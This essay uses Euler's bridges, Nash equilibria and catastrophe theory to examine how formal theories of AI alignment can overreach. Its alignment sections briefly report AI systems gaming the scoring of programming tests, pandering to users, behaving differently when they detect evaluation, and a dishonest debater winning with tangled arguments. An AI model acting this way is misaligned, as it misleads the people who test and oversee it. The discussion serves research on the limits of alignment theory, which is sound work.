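# What past mathematical overreach teaches about judging formal theories of AI alignment

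## What a formal theory claims and how it can overreach

A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions, and results derived from them, used to describe something in the world. Newton's mechanics is an example. Every formalism fails outside some range, and enthusiasts have applied several well beyond theirs. The best-known case is catastrophe theory, whose cusp model describes how slow changes in two causes produce sudden jumps in one outcome. Other cases are information theory, cybernetics and the "positivity ratio" in psychology.

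Some researchers hope to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, as Newton did for moving bodies. Alignment roughly means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend. An alignment framework is a formal theory meant to explain or predict whether a system will do so, or to guarantee that it will. Even if its mathematics is flawless, such a framework can leave readers with a false belief about AI.

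### Four parts

The first part of a formal theory is its definitions, which fix what the words mean inside the mathematics. The second is the theorem, which follows from the definitions. The third is the bridging assumptions, which are non-mathematical claims that a real thing satisfies a definition or condition in the theorem. The last is the claim about the world, which is usually what readers remember.

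A correct proof establishes only its theorem. It gives no reason to think that the definitions describe anything interesting, and it cannot show that a real object fits them. If a bridging assumption is false, the claim about the world loses its support, even though the theorem is still true. Overreach means claiming more about the world than the theorem and its bridging assumptions support. People can easily overreach in good faith, because the certainty of a proof tends to make claims presented alongside it seem certain too.

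### The bridges of Königsberg

The river Pregel divided the Prussian city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, into four areas of land joined by seven bridges. In August 1735, Leonhard Euler presented to the St Petersburg Academy an answer to whether someone could walk through the city and cross every bridge exactly once. The mathematicians Brian Hopkins and Robin Wilson reconstructed Euler's argument in *The Truth about Königsberg* (2004), which Hanspeter Kraft reprints in *Das Problem der Königsberger Brücken*.

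Euler wrote each route as a string of letters, one for each area the walker stands in. A route over seven bridges has exactly eight letters, one for the start and one for each crossing. He then worked out how often each letter must appear. If an odd number *k* of bridges leads to an area, its letter must appear (*k* + 1)/2 times, wherever the walk begins. Five bridges led to the island, so its letter must appear three times. Three bridges led to each of the other three areas, so their letters must appear twice each. That makes 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 letters, but a route has only eight, so the walk is impossible.

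The mathematics magazine Plus gives the shorter argument that most people learn today. A walker who enters an area by one bridge has to leave it by another, which uses the bridges in pairs. Only the areas where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but all four areas of Königsberg did.

Euler reached this conclusion without assuming it. He started from a list of which bridges went where, which anyone in the city could have written down, and he told a correspondent in Vienna that no one had yet shown the walk to be either possible or impossible. His result also applies to any other town, real or imaginary. If more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, no such walk exists. Euler tried his method on an imaginary layout with fifteen bridges, found that a walk should exist, and wrote one out.

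The claim about Königsberg depends on the bridging assumptions that the map is right and that walkers cross the river only by the bridges on it. If the map had left out one bridge between two of the three outer areas, the correct counts would be 5, 4, 4 and 3. Only two of these are odd, so the walk would be possible and the claim would be false, even though the proof had not changed. Nobody worries about this, because anyone could check the map on foot in an afternoon.

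Euler stated three conclusions: the walk is impossible with more than two odd areas, possible with exactly two, and possible with none. Hopkins and Wilson point out that he rigorously proved only the impossibility. The first satisfactory proof of the other two appeared in 1871, in a posthumous paper by Carl Hierholzer. Anyone who credited Euler's proof with all three conclusions was mistaken about what he had proved, even though the conclusions are true.

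### A formula from which nothing follows

The invented formula trust = honesty × competence is an example of relabelling, which means restating a known fact in mathematical terms without gaining any new consequence, prediction or constraint. The formula implies that trust is zero when honesty is zero, however competent the person, and that raising either factor raises trust if the other is above zero. But whoever wrote it already believed both of these things and picked multiplication because it fits them. Rearranging the formula to honesty = trust ÷ competence adds no further fact about people.

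Spurious quantification means giving numbers to something without a measurement that justifies them. For example, someone rates a colleague 0.8 for honesty and 0.5 for competence, then multiplies the ratings to get a trust score of 0.4. One symptom is that the formula can change and nobody has grounds to object. If trust were the smaller of the two ratings instead of their product, the colleague would score 0.5. Both formulas give zero trust for zero honesty, and no observation favours one score over the other.

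The formula trust = honesty × competence would be testable if psychologists could measure all three quantities separately. It would then predict that halving honesty halves trust at every level of competence. If trust were instead the smaller of honesty and competence, halving the honesty of a very honest but incompetent person would not change trust. An experiment could decide between the two rules. The same formula can therefore be a relabelling in one paper and a hypothesis in another, depending on what has been measured.

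The difficulty of a theory's mathematics doesn't determine whether the theory is useful. In *John Nash and “A Beautiful Mind”*, John Milnor (1998) wrote that pure mathematicians judge work by its depth, but he thought mathematics applied to another field should be judged by how much it increases our understanding of the real world. His example was John Nash's thesis on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Nash defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. He then used a known theorem to prove that at least one equilibrium always exists. Milnor found this ingenious but not surprising as mathematics, yet called it revolutionary as applied mathematics.

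Milnor was much less enthusiastic about the earlier theory of many-player games by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He and Nash had both taken part in an experiment on such games, and Milnor knew of no study that had found much correlation between that theory's "solutions" and the real world.

The later history of Nash's idea also shows that the four parts can be separated and recombined. Economists at first read an equilibrium as the outcome of careful reasoning by ideally rational players. Then biologists applied it to insects, which hardly reason at all, and experimenters found that people who reach an equilibrium typically get there by trial and error, as the economist Ken Binmore observed in a passage that Milnor quotes. The theorem stayed the same, but a better bridging assumption replaced the old one. Milnor's other evidence is weaker, because it compares two auctions in different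 countries that differed in many ways besides the use of game theory. A 1994 American auction of radio spectrum, which experts in game theory designed, raised more than $10 billion, while a New Zealand auction without such a design brought in about 15 percent of what the government expected.

### What a theorem about alignment would have to connect

Alignment is hard to define. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, gives a common definition as ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviours match what its creators or operators intend. But it acknowledges that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, much research tries only to make AI behave as intended. A theory that begins with "let the system's goal be *G*" therefore already makes a substantial bridging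 assumption.

The survey uses three terms from engineering that correspond well to the four parts. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification means checking that the system meets the specification, which can end in a proof. Validation means checking that the specification is what people need, which can't be proved because what people need is not a mathematical object.

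| Part | Königsberg | A proof about an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | Areas, bridges, routes | A model of the system, its possible inputs, a specification |
| Theorem | More than two odd areas, no route | Every system of this kind meets the specification |
| Bridging assumptions | The map is complete; walkers use the bridges | The running system fits the model; the specification captures what people want |
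| Claim about the world | Nobody can take this walk | This system will behave as its designers intend |

The assumption about what people want has already failed in practice, even where no theorem was involved. Developers who train a chatbot to say things that users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. Singapore AISI also describes an AI system that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and passed the tests without solving the problems. A proof that either system would score well could have been correct without showing that the system did what people wanted.

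### The case for theorems

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, gave the main argument for theory on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, don't exist yet, so nobody has data from them. Researchers can study the strongest current models and hope that the lessons carry over, build small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or write down a mathematical model of the later system and reason about that.

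Irving doubts that what a model learns on one kind of task will carry over to another, partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained mostly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After the team also trained it on poetry, it stayed inoffensive on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. One old and weak model proves little about new ones, and Irving grants that generalisation may improve as models do. A racist poem in a laboratory does little harm, however. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can fix them, and a very capable system acting against its operators might prevent them from doing either.

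Pre-release tests are also getting harder to interpret. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. When a model does this, its good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how it will behave after release.

In principle, a theorem can avoid both difficulties because it covers everything that meets its conditions, including things that do not exist yet, just as Euler's result covers unbuilt towns. Resolution aims for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerably low level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some algorithms that learn from reward, but not for neural networks, the technology behind all the leading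 systems. Resolution does not aim to prove one for neural networks. It aims for guarantees that rest on assumptions about training, in the hope that they will provide confidence even where those assumptions do not strictly hold.

That hope needs its own argument. Engineers often use theorems whose conditions are only roughly true, and this works when they can show that a small violation changes the result only slightly. It would not work for Königsberg, where one overlooked bridge reverses the answer. The proof of an alignment theorem does not show how much a small violation of its conditions would change the conclusion.

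Theory can also be useful for finding obstacles. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the hope is that the honest side wins. Beth Barnes tried it at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. The dishonest side could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither debater could locate the flaw. Experiments revealed the problem, but Irving notes that it is easy to model mathematically. He expects it to threaten any method in which stronger systems help to supervise themselves, and he knows of no good solution.

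The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million for this research, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

### The case against

The deepest objection is that alignment may have no mathematical core. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" in 2018 to the view that intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Momentum is just mass times velocity. An animal's fitness depends on its whole body and everything around it, and no biologist can write a short equation for it. If intelligence is like fitness, a tidy theory of intelligent agents will leave out most of what matters. This worry is serious, but it doesn't rule out all useful mathematics. Biologists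 have no formula for the fitness of a particular peacock, yet they still learn a good deal from mathematics, including Nash's.

Dan Hendrycks's AI safety textbook makes a related point in its section *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, which distinguishes puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A school timetable is a puzzle because all the information is available at the start and logic is enough to solve it. The Königsberg bridge question was also a puzzle in this sense. A refrigerator that will not cool is a problem because someone has to investigate before fixing it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, with no single right answer and remedies that can backfire. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people bought more sugary bottled drinks. The chapter's *Conclusion* classes AI safety as a wicked problem and rejects the idea that anyone can solve it once and for all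 as a mathematical puzzle.

The textbook predicts that making AI safe will take trial and error, but advocates of theory fear that the errors would be too dangerous. The textbook warns that systems that are safe when small may not stay safe when developers scale them up, which is also a reason against relying on experiments with small models. Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will advance and how much warning people will get, and no theorem helps answer those questions.

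A commenter on the forum post *A brief case for theorems* listed crash testing, burglar-proofing, banknote security and several other fields, and could think of none in which theorem-proving helps much. The reply was that computer security does rely on proofs. Both have a point. Software is itself a formal object, so relatively few assumptions are needed to connect a proof to the program it describes. An AI system is also software, but when it deals with people, proofs about what will happen also need assumptions about those people, who, like burglars, are not formal objects.

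Time is also short. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces research into the basic mathematics of agents and admits that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Resolution's answer is to have AI do much of the research. Irving argues that theory suits automation because a machine can check a proof, and Resolution cites recent mathematical results by AI models, including the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But automating proofs speeds up only the second of the four parts. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It also expects its own proofs to concern toy settings, so experiments could still add confidence after a formal proof.

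Claiming that theorems carry over to future systems can also make a theory hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticising a particular argument that advanced AI will be hostile, objects that a theory which predicts things only about future superintelligent systems is functionally unfalsifiable. The essay is about an informal theory, but its objection applies almost unchanged to formal ones. Experiments can refute a bridging assumption but not a theorem, and if the assumption concerns only machines that do not exist, nobody can check it until they do. An alignment framework escapes the objection if some of its assumptions also apply to present systems, where researchers can test them.

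## Catastrophe theory and the models built on it

Catastrophe theory rests on a sound theorem, but the bridging assumptions behind its applications range from very safe to very doubtful. A "catastrophe" in this theory is any sudden change of state, harmful or not. The French mathematician René Thom invented the theory in the 1960s, mainly to understand how living things acquire their forms. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman then applied it to dogs, stock exchanges and a prison.

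### Valleys that disappear

A ball on a hilly track covered in thick treacle rolls downhill without building up speed and stops at the bottom of a valley. The height of the track at position *x* is the potential function *V*(*x*), and the system settles at its low points. The ball's velocity is d*x*/d*t* = −*V*′(*x*), so it always moves downhill and stops where the slope is zero. The slope is also zero on a hilltop, but a ball balanced there rolls away at the slightest push.

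Now suppose someone reshapes the track by turning a few knobs, slowly enough for the ball to keep settling. The knob settings are the control variables. Usually the bottom of the valley shifts a little and the ball follows. But a valley can get shallower until its bottom meets the neighbouring hilltop and both disappear. The ball then rolls to another valley, which may be far away, even though the last turn of a knob was tiny.

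### The cusp in numbers

The cusp model has one state variable, *x*, and two controls, *a* and *b*:

*V*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *bx*²/2 − *ax*

The track's slope is *x*³ − *bx* − *a*, so the equilibria are the points where this is zero. An equilibrium is a valley bottom if 3*x*² − *b* is positive there and a hilltop if it is negative. Changing *a* tilts the track, while *b* determines whether it can have two valleys.

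A valley disappears where 3*x*² − *b* and the slope are both zero. Eliminating *x* from these two equations gives 27*a*² = 4*b*³. Plotted with *a* and *b* as axes, this equation is a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. There are two valleys when the point (*a*, *b*) lies inside the curve and one when it lies outside.

With *b* = 3, the curve is at *a* = 2 and *a* = −2. The table shows where the ball is as *a* slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then falls back.

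| *a* | *x* while *a* rises | *x* while *a* falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2 | 1, then a jump to −2 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1, then a jump to 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

At *a* = 2 the equation factorises as (*x* + 1)²(*x* − 2) = 0. The valley at *x* = −1 has merged with a hilltop, so the ball jumps to the only valley left, at *x* = 2. If *a* is then lowered, the ball stays in the right-hand valley until *a* reaches −2, where it jumps from *x* = 1 to *x* = −2.

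This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. At *a* = 0 the ball may be at −1.73 or 1.73, and the controls alone don't determine which. Many such systems with different histories would form two clusters with a gap between them, which is called bimodality.

Hysteresis also depends on the assumption that random knocks rarely carry the ball over the hill between the valleys. At *a* = 1 the right-hand valley is much deeper, with *V* about −4.06 against −0.61 on the left. A ball on the left stays there only because it would have to climb about 0.78 to get out. If knocks often carried it over the hill, it would spend most of its time in the deeper valley. It would then tend to switch near *a* = 0 in both directions, and the hysteresis would disappear. Water usually behaves like this, boiling and condensing at the same temperature, as Zeeman explained in *Catastrophe Theory* (Scientific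 American, 1976). But careful heating can take liquid water well past its boiling point before it boils.

If *b* is negative, there is only one valley and *x* never jumps. With *b* = −3, raising *a* from −4 to 4 moves *x* smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose instead that *a* is held at 0.01 in one system and −0.01 in another. At *b* = −3 their states differ by less than 0.01, but slowly raising *b* to 3 takes them to about 1.73 and −1.73. Zeeman called this divergence.

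### What Thom proved

It is easy to write down a potential that produces a jump, but Thom showed that, under certain conditions, only a few kinds of jump are possible. *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, a paper on the device described below, lists the conditions. The system must settle at a local minimum of a potential, lose energy fast enough not to oscillate, and have at most four controls. It must also be structurally stable, meaning that a slightly different potential would give the same qualitative behaviour.

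There are then seven types, which Thom called elementary catastrophes:

| Controls | New types | State variables needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fold | 1 |
| 2 | Cusp | 1 |
| 3 | Swallowtail | 1 |
| 3 | Hyperbolic umbilic, elliptic umbilic | 2 |
| 4 | Butterfly | 1 |
| 4 | Parabolic umbilic | 2 |

Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, gives the exact statement for two controls. Let *W*(*c*, *v*) be a potential with controls *c* and any number of internal variables *v*. Two potentials are equivalent if a smooth change of variables, *c*′ = *γ*(*c*) and *v*′ = *φ*(*c*, *v*), turns one into the other, apart from an added term that depends only on the controls. Such a term raises or lowers the whole track without moving its valleys. Near any equilibrium, a generic potential is equivalent to one of three forms: an ordinary equilibrium that does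 not jump, a fold or a cusp.

"Generic" roughly means free of special coincidences. For example, if *a* is held at exactly zero in the cusp model while *b* increases, the single valley splits into two symmetrical ones at *b* = 0. This split is not on Thom's list, which has only the fold for one control, because it depends on *a* being exactly zero. With *a* = 0.01, the original valley moves to the right, and a second one appears separately, through a fold, when *b* reaches about 0.09. Robbin notes that generic potentials can approximate any potential as closely as one likes, so ignoring non-generic ones is often reasonable, though less so when something enforces a symmetry.

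The theorem implies that if a system has only two controls, its jumps near a given point involve just one combination of its internal variables, even if there are a thousand of them. The other combinations contribute only squared terms, which create no jumps. This reduction follows from the theorem's conditions, so a modeller does not have to assume it.

But the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular system has a potential. It is also local, meaning that it describes only what happens near a point, and a real system may have several folds and cusps in different places. The changes of variable can stretch and bend the axes, so the theorem doesn't predict that anything will jump at *a* = 2. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Catastrophe Theory*, notes that social scientists who used the theorem did not always appreciate its local nature or these changes of variable.

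Thom's list also does not cover every sudden change. A system can begin to oscillate, or become chaotic, without following any of the seven patterns. Zeeman acknowledged that jumps between repeating cycles need a wider theory. Yet he also told his readers that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect. In an essay for Johnson and Lacher's report *Catastrophe Theory* (1983), Ian Stewart, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, flatly denied that the theorem covers all discontinuous relationships. He attributed the belief that it does to misreadings of popular articles. That seems generous to Zeeman, whose popular article made the claim outright.

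Zeeman also suggested working backwards from five symptoms: bimodality, sudden jumps, hysteresis, divergence and a range of in-between behaviour that never occurs. He advised anyone who found one to look for the other four, and considered a process with more than one a candidate for the cusp model. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but the theorem starts from a potential, so observing the symptoms doesn't prove that a potential exists. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has two modes, sudden jumps and hysteresis because an engineer chose two thresholds, not because a valley in a potential disappears.

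### The rubber-band machine

A device Zeeman invented meets the conditions best. It is a cardboard disk that turns on a pin through its centre, with two rubber bands attached near the rim. The far end of the first band is fixed to a board, and the operator moves the far end of the second. The controls are the two coordinates of the end the operator moves, and the state is the angle of the disk.

Most movements of the free end turn the disk smoothly, but some make it swing suddenly to the other side. The points where this happens form a diamond-shaped curve with four cusps. If the operator moves the free end across the diamond and back, the disk jumps at a different edge each way, as in the table for *b* = 3. The cusps at the sides are upside down, with two hilltops around one valley, so the disk has only one stable position inside them.

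Anyone with a ruler can measure the controls and the angle. We also know that the potential is the energy stored in the stretched bands, and that friction makes the disk settle where this energy is lowest. Robbin admits to having no good formula for the energy of real rubber, but shows why this matters little. If one plausible formula can be blended gradually into another, and every blend is generic, the two are equivalent and give the same pattern of jumps.

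Catastrophe theory is equally well founded for several other systems in physics. A compressed beam buckles upwards, and a growing load then makes it snap downwards. Compression corresponds to *b* and load to *a*. Zeeman also reported that the physicist Michael Berry had used the theory to predict new patterns of focused light and fluid flow, and had confirmed them by experiment. Stewart explained that in all these cases physicists start from established equations and deduce the catastrophe. In the social sciences and much of biology, modellers had no such equations, so they hypothesised the catastrophe from what they observed.

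### The angry and frightened dog

The dog model was Zeeman's main example for general readers. Its controls are rage and fear, and its state runs from retreat through cowering, neutrality and growling to attack. In the notation above, *a* corresponds roughly to rage minus fear, and *b* to how strong both are together. A dog that is both very angry and very frightened is likely to either attack or flee, and unlikely to remain neutral. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more afraid, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees, while a cowering dog that becomes steadily angrier suddenly attacks.

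Zeeman took his proposed measurements from Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour. An open mouth and bared teeth would show rage, and flattened ears would show fear. But the article contains no data from dogs. It also assumes a potential, for which Zeeman replaced energy with the likelihood of each behaviour turned upside down, so that the likeliest behaviour sits at the bottom of a valley. To explain what keeps the dog there, he suggested that networks in the emotional parts of the brain settle into stable states. He conceded that many brain states are probably repeating cycles, to which Thom's list does not apply, and that the model could not yet be said to explain the behaviour.

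Even though aggression is complicated, Stewart pointed out that the model can put it on one scale, because the theorem reduces a thousand behavioural variables to one. He thought the real difficulty was holding constant every influence other than rage and fear. Physicists can purify copper before they measure its resistance, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog". Stewart's defence of the single scale works only if a potential function governs the dog's behaviour.

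A version for fish that nest on coral reefs gave a prediction that is easier to check. The model's controls are the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest. A fish that chases an intruder away from its nest should give up at a certain distance. Because of hysteresis, a fish fleeing back to its nest should turn and fight only when it is closer in than that. An observer could measure both distances without knowing anything about a fish's brain.

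### Fundamentalists and chartists

Zeeman's 1974 model of stock exchanges has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists judge shares by economic facts such as dividends, while chartists look for patterns in past prices. The state *x* is the rate at which a share index rises or falls. The controls are *a*, the excess demand for shares, and *b*, the proportion of the market held by speculators.

When speculators hold a large share of a rising market, a modest fall in demand can remove the valley that the market is in, and prices crash. The crash is larger when speculators hold more. In the standard cusp, the jump has size 3√(*b*/3), so quadrupling *b* doubles it. But the cusp is symmetrical, so on its own it allows sudden upward jumps as readily as crashes. To explain why markets usually recover slowly, Zeeman added a feedback in which a falling market drives speculators away, lowering *b* until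 there is only one valley and prices can rise smoothly. This feedback is a reasonable hypothesis about traders, but it does not come from Thom's theorem.

Anyone can look up the index, but Zeeman was much less certain about *b*, writing in the 1976 article only that it "might be related" to the balance between speculators and long-term investors. Neither he nor anyone else had shown that a stock market minimises a potential. Barunik and Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, call his work a purely qualitative description, though they credit it as one of the first models with different types of interacting trader. Economists later built many more such models.

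Barunik and Kukacka also tested the cusp on almost 27 years of American share prices. They used a version with random noise, developed by the statistician Loren Cobb, in which the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−*V*/*σ*), where *σ* sets the strength of the noise, so two valleys in *V* appear as two peaks in the data. Cobb's method requires noise of constant strength, which stock markets do not have, so Barunik and Kukacka estimated each day's volatility from high-frequency prices and divided the day's return by it. They found signs of the cusp in only the first half of the period. This is some evidence that the model describes certain markets at certain times, which is less than Zeeman's account suggests.

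### The disturbances at Gartree

Gartree, a high-security prison in the English Midlands, had a series of disturbances in 1972. Hall, Harrison and colleagues (1976), including Zeeman, modelled them in the British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology. A cusp model of a prison needs measures of disorder (*x*) and of two causes of disorder (*a* and *b*).

Prison records can supply numbers, but treating a count as a measure of a cause is a bridging assumption. For example, a modeller might use the number of punishments to measure a cause of disorder. But staff may punish more people because there is more disorder, in which case the supposed cause is partly an effect.

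The assumption of a potential is harder to defend for the prison than for the dog, where Zeeman could at least point to the brain. A prison contains hundreds of people who react to one another and to events outside, and it is hard to see what quantity they would jointly minimise. If no such quantity exists, counting more things will not fix the model. It also seems unlikely that only two controls are at work.

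### A language for the "inexact" sciences

In the Scientific American article, Zeeman also suggested that catastrophe theory could provide "a mathematical language for the hitherto 'inexact' sciences", and expected its most important applications to be in biology and the social sciences. He offered cusp models of arguments, self-pity and decisions to go to war. He used one of them to advise that it is best to state one's case and leave if an argument is likely to cause both anger and fear.

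Zeeman's most ambitious example was a butterfly model of anorexia, whose four controls were hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control and reassurance. He developed it with J. Hevesi, a psychotherapist who treated anorexia with trances. Zeeman wrote that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only Hevesi's patients said they were completely cured. Even if that was true, it was evidence for the therapy rather than the model.

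Zeeman looked forward to experiments on the models over the next decade, and wrote that nobody could judge the method's true worth until then. Critics attacked the method within a year or two, without waiting for the results. In 1983 Stewart, who was sympathetic, still described most of the social-science models as qualitative and speculative. He discussed three lines of work that had, unusually, reached experiment and evaluation. They concerned an underactive thyroid, territorial fish, and pictures that people can see in more than one way.

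## The objections to catastrophe theory and which of them held

The critics of catastrophe theory were right about most models of people and institutions, but some of their arguments were weak, and parts of the theory survived in other fields. The dispute became public in 1977, when the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the theory's applications in Nature. The journal then printed several replies under the heading "In Support of Catastrophe Theory". One was by John Guckenheimer, a mathematician who had himself raised a technical objection in 1973.

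Expectations for catastrophe theory had been very high. Smale (1978), a leading expert on dynamical systems, reviewed Zeeman's collected papers for the American Mathematical Society. According to Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, the review mentions an announcement for one of Zeeman's lectures that quoted a description of the theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus.

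### Restating that jumps occur

The main example in Sussmann and Zahler's *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) is a cusp model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard. In the model, when both the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting are high, opinion splits between hawks and doves, and policy can switch suddenly from one side to the other. Sussmann and Zahler objected that such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

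But the cusp also constrains where the jumps happen. In the standard model, the jumps up and down occur at *a* = 2(*b*/3)^(3/2) and *a* = −2(*b*/3)^(3/2), so the gap between them is 4(*b*/3)^(3/2). If *b* quadruples, which doubles the size of the jump, the gap becomes eight times as wide. This relationship still holds approximately near the cusp point if a modeller stretches the axes smoothly, as Thom's theorem allows. Measurements could therefore refute a cusp model even where jumps do occur.

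Nobody could make those measurements for the war model. People can rank threats from mild to grave, but the ranking doesn't fix how far apart they are. Replacing every rating with its cube root would preserve the order but turn the factor of eight into a factor of two. The charge of relabelling therefore holds against the war model, though it would not hold against a cusp model of a loaded beam, where an engineer can measure the force.

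### The missing work for Thom's theorem

Sussmann and Zahler also argued that the models used no deep mathematics and that Thom's theorem was uninformative for applications. A simple check is to delete the theorem from a model and see what changes. If Zeeman had just assumed the equation *x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0 for his angry and frightened dog, all his predictions would have been the same. The theorem would have added something only if he had first shown that a potential governs the dog's behaviour and that rage and fear are the only controls, because it would then have ruled out other patterns of jumps.

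Most applications in economics used only the fold and the cusp. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser 2003) points out that the mathematician Hassler Whitney had already described both in 1955. So even the models' geometry depended little on Thom's longer list of catastrophes.

Thom thought that scientists who have explicit equations no longer need a catastrophe model. In *To Predict is not to Explain* (2010), a translation of interviews from around 1990, he gave the example of nerve impulses in the squid. The theorem still has a narrow use where scientists know that a potential exists but don't know its formula, as with Zeeman's rubber-band machine, but the critics were right about the social models.

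### No potential

The lack of a known potential was the most damaging objection, but it needs qualifying. A potential always exists if a model has one state variable whose rate of change, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), depends only on that variable and the controls, because the modeller can define *V* as minus the integral of *f*.

With two state variables, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*), a potential exists only if ∂*f*/∂*y* = ∂*g*/∂*x*. Roughly, this means that *x* and *y* must have the same effect on each other. Foxes and rabbits do not meet this condition, since extra rabbits help foxes and extra foxes harm rabbits. There is no reason to expect prisoners and guards, or buyers and sellers, to meet it either. A modeller who describes a whole prison by a single variable, disorder, automatically gets a potential, but only by assuming that nothing else about the prison, apart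 from the controls, affects how disorder changes.

Some economic models meet the condition. Rosser lists David Rand's and Yves Balasko's models of general equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand in every market at once, and Tönu Puu's models of regional trade. But Balasko later sided with the critics because he thought few economic systems would qualify, and Rosser considers this a strong argument.

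The economist Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested a weaker requirement in 1989. A system may need only a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system moves, though not necessarily by the steepest path. Many models have one. But showing that the quantity always falls requires equations, and, as Rosser notes, this generally can't be done for a purely qualitative model.

Smale objected more broadly that the theory joined two basic ideas, dynamical systems and the singularities of maps, "in an arbitrary and constrained way" (quoted in *catastrophe theory ii*, 2021). The main constraint is that the theory requires a potential. "Constrained" therefore seems fair to me, but the constraint doesn't seem arbitrary, because Thom could not have had such a short and complete list without it.

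Folds and cusps also occur in systems without a potential. When one combination of variables is about to lose stability without oscillating, and all the others settle quickly, the centre manifold theorem reduces the system near that point to a single variable. A one-variable system always has a potential. So the modellers could not rely on Thom's theorem for systems that lacked a potential, but the jumps they described could still be folds.

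### Time as a control

Guckenheimer objected in 1973 that time cannot serve as one of the controls. The theorem allows smooth changes of variable that can mix the controls. Mixing temperature with pressure does no harm, but mixing time with position can reverse the order of events. If we replace time *t* with *t* + 2*p*, where *p* is position, an event at position 1 and time 0 moves to time 2. It then comes after an event at position 0 and time 1, which doesn't move.

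This was more of a problem for Thom than for Zeeman. Thom wanted to explain how embryos and other natural objects take shape, and he says in the interviews that his original theory used only space and time as controls. Zeeman's models of dogs, markets and prisons used other quantities. In 1983 Thom replied that a modeller can embed the catastrophe in a larger system that includes time, as long as the larger system cuts cleanly across the set of catastrophe points. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to check. He concludes that models with time as an explicit control are not really catastrophe theory.

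### Counting sick prisoners at Gartree

In the model of the disturbances at Gartree prison, disorder had two causes, which its authors called alienation and tension. According to Rosser, they measured alienation by adding up punishments and segregations, and tension by adding up sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. Critics called these variables arbitrary.

Suppose that one week has 10 cases of sickness, 2 applications and 3 welfare visits, while the next has 4, 6 and 8. If tension is the sum of these counts, it rises from 15 to 18. If each case of sickness counts double, it falls from 25 to 22. Nothing in the theory determines the weights. Thom's theorem allows a modeller to stretch the scale of tension, but stretching cannot change which week has the higher total. Welfare visits might even need to be subtracted, since a visit might calm a prisoner.

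The authors plotted their data and saw two cusp surfaces in the points. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory and has built such models, agrees that most of the criticism of the variables and the statistics was valid. I think this is a clear case of spurious quantification, because nobody had shown that summing real counts measured tension or alienation. The authors could have made a stronger case by deciding in advance how to sum the counts, then using the sums to forecast disturbances in another prison.

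By 1983, reviewers were turning this objection into advice for funders. In a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Johnson and Lacher recommended funding applied projects only if the applicants named their variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables they could measure and how. They also warned against proposals that confused the model with reality or promised to solve major problems with little effort.

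### Fitting a surface to a few points

Sussmann and Zahler argued that any surface can be fitted to a set of points, so local data can never confirm the shape of the whole surface. Rosser rightly objects that this would rule out testing almost any nonlinear statistical model. A cusp model can also fail a statistical test. When Barunik and Kukacka applied one to American share prices, they found signs of a cusp in only half of the period they studied.

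A weaker version of the objection does hold, because a flexible model can fit a small number of jumps convincingly by luck. Fischer and Jammernegg fitted a cusp to American inflation between 1957 and 1983, with the cusp point at about 7 percent for both unemployment and expected inflation. In their account, the economy jumped to higher inflation in 1973–74, came back down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and returned gradually after 1980 by going around the cusp point.

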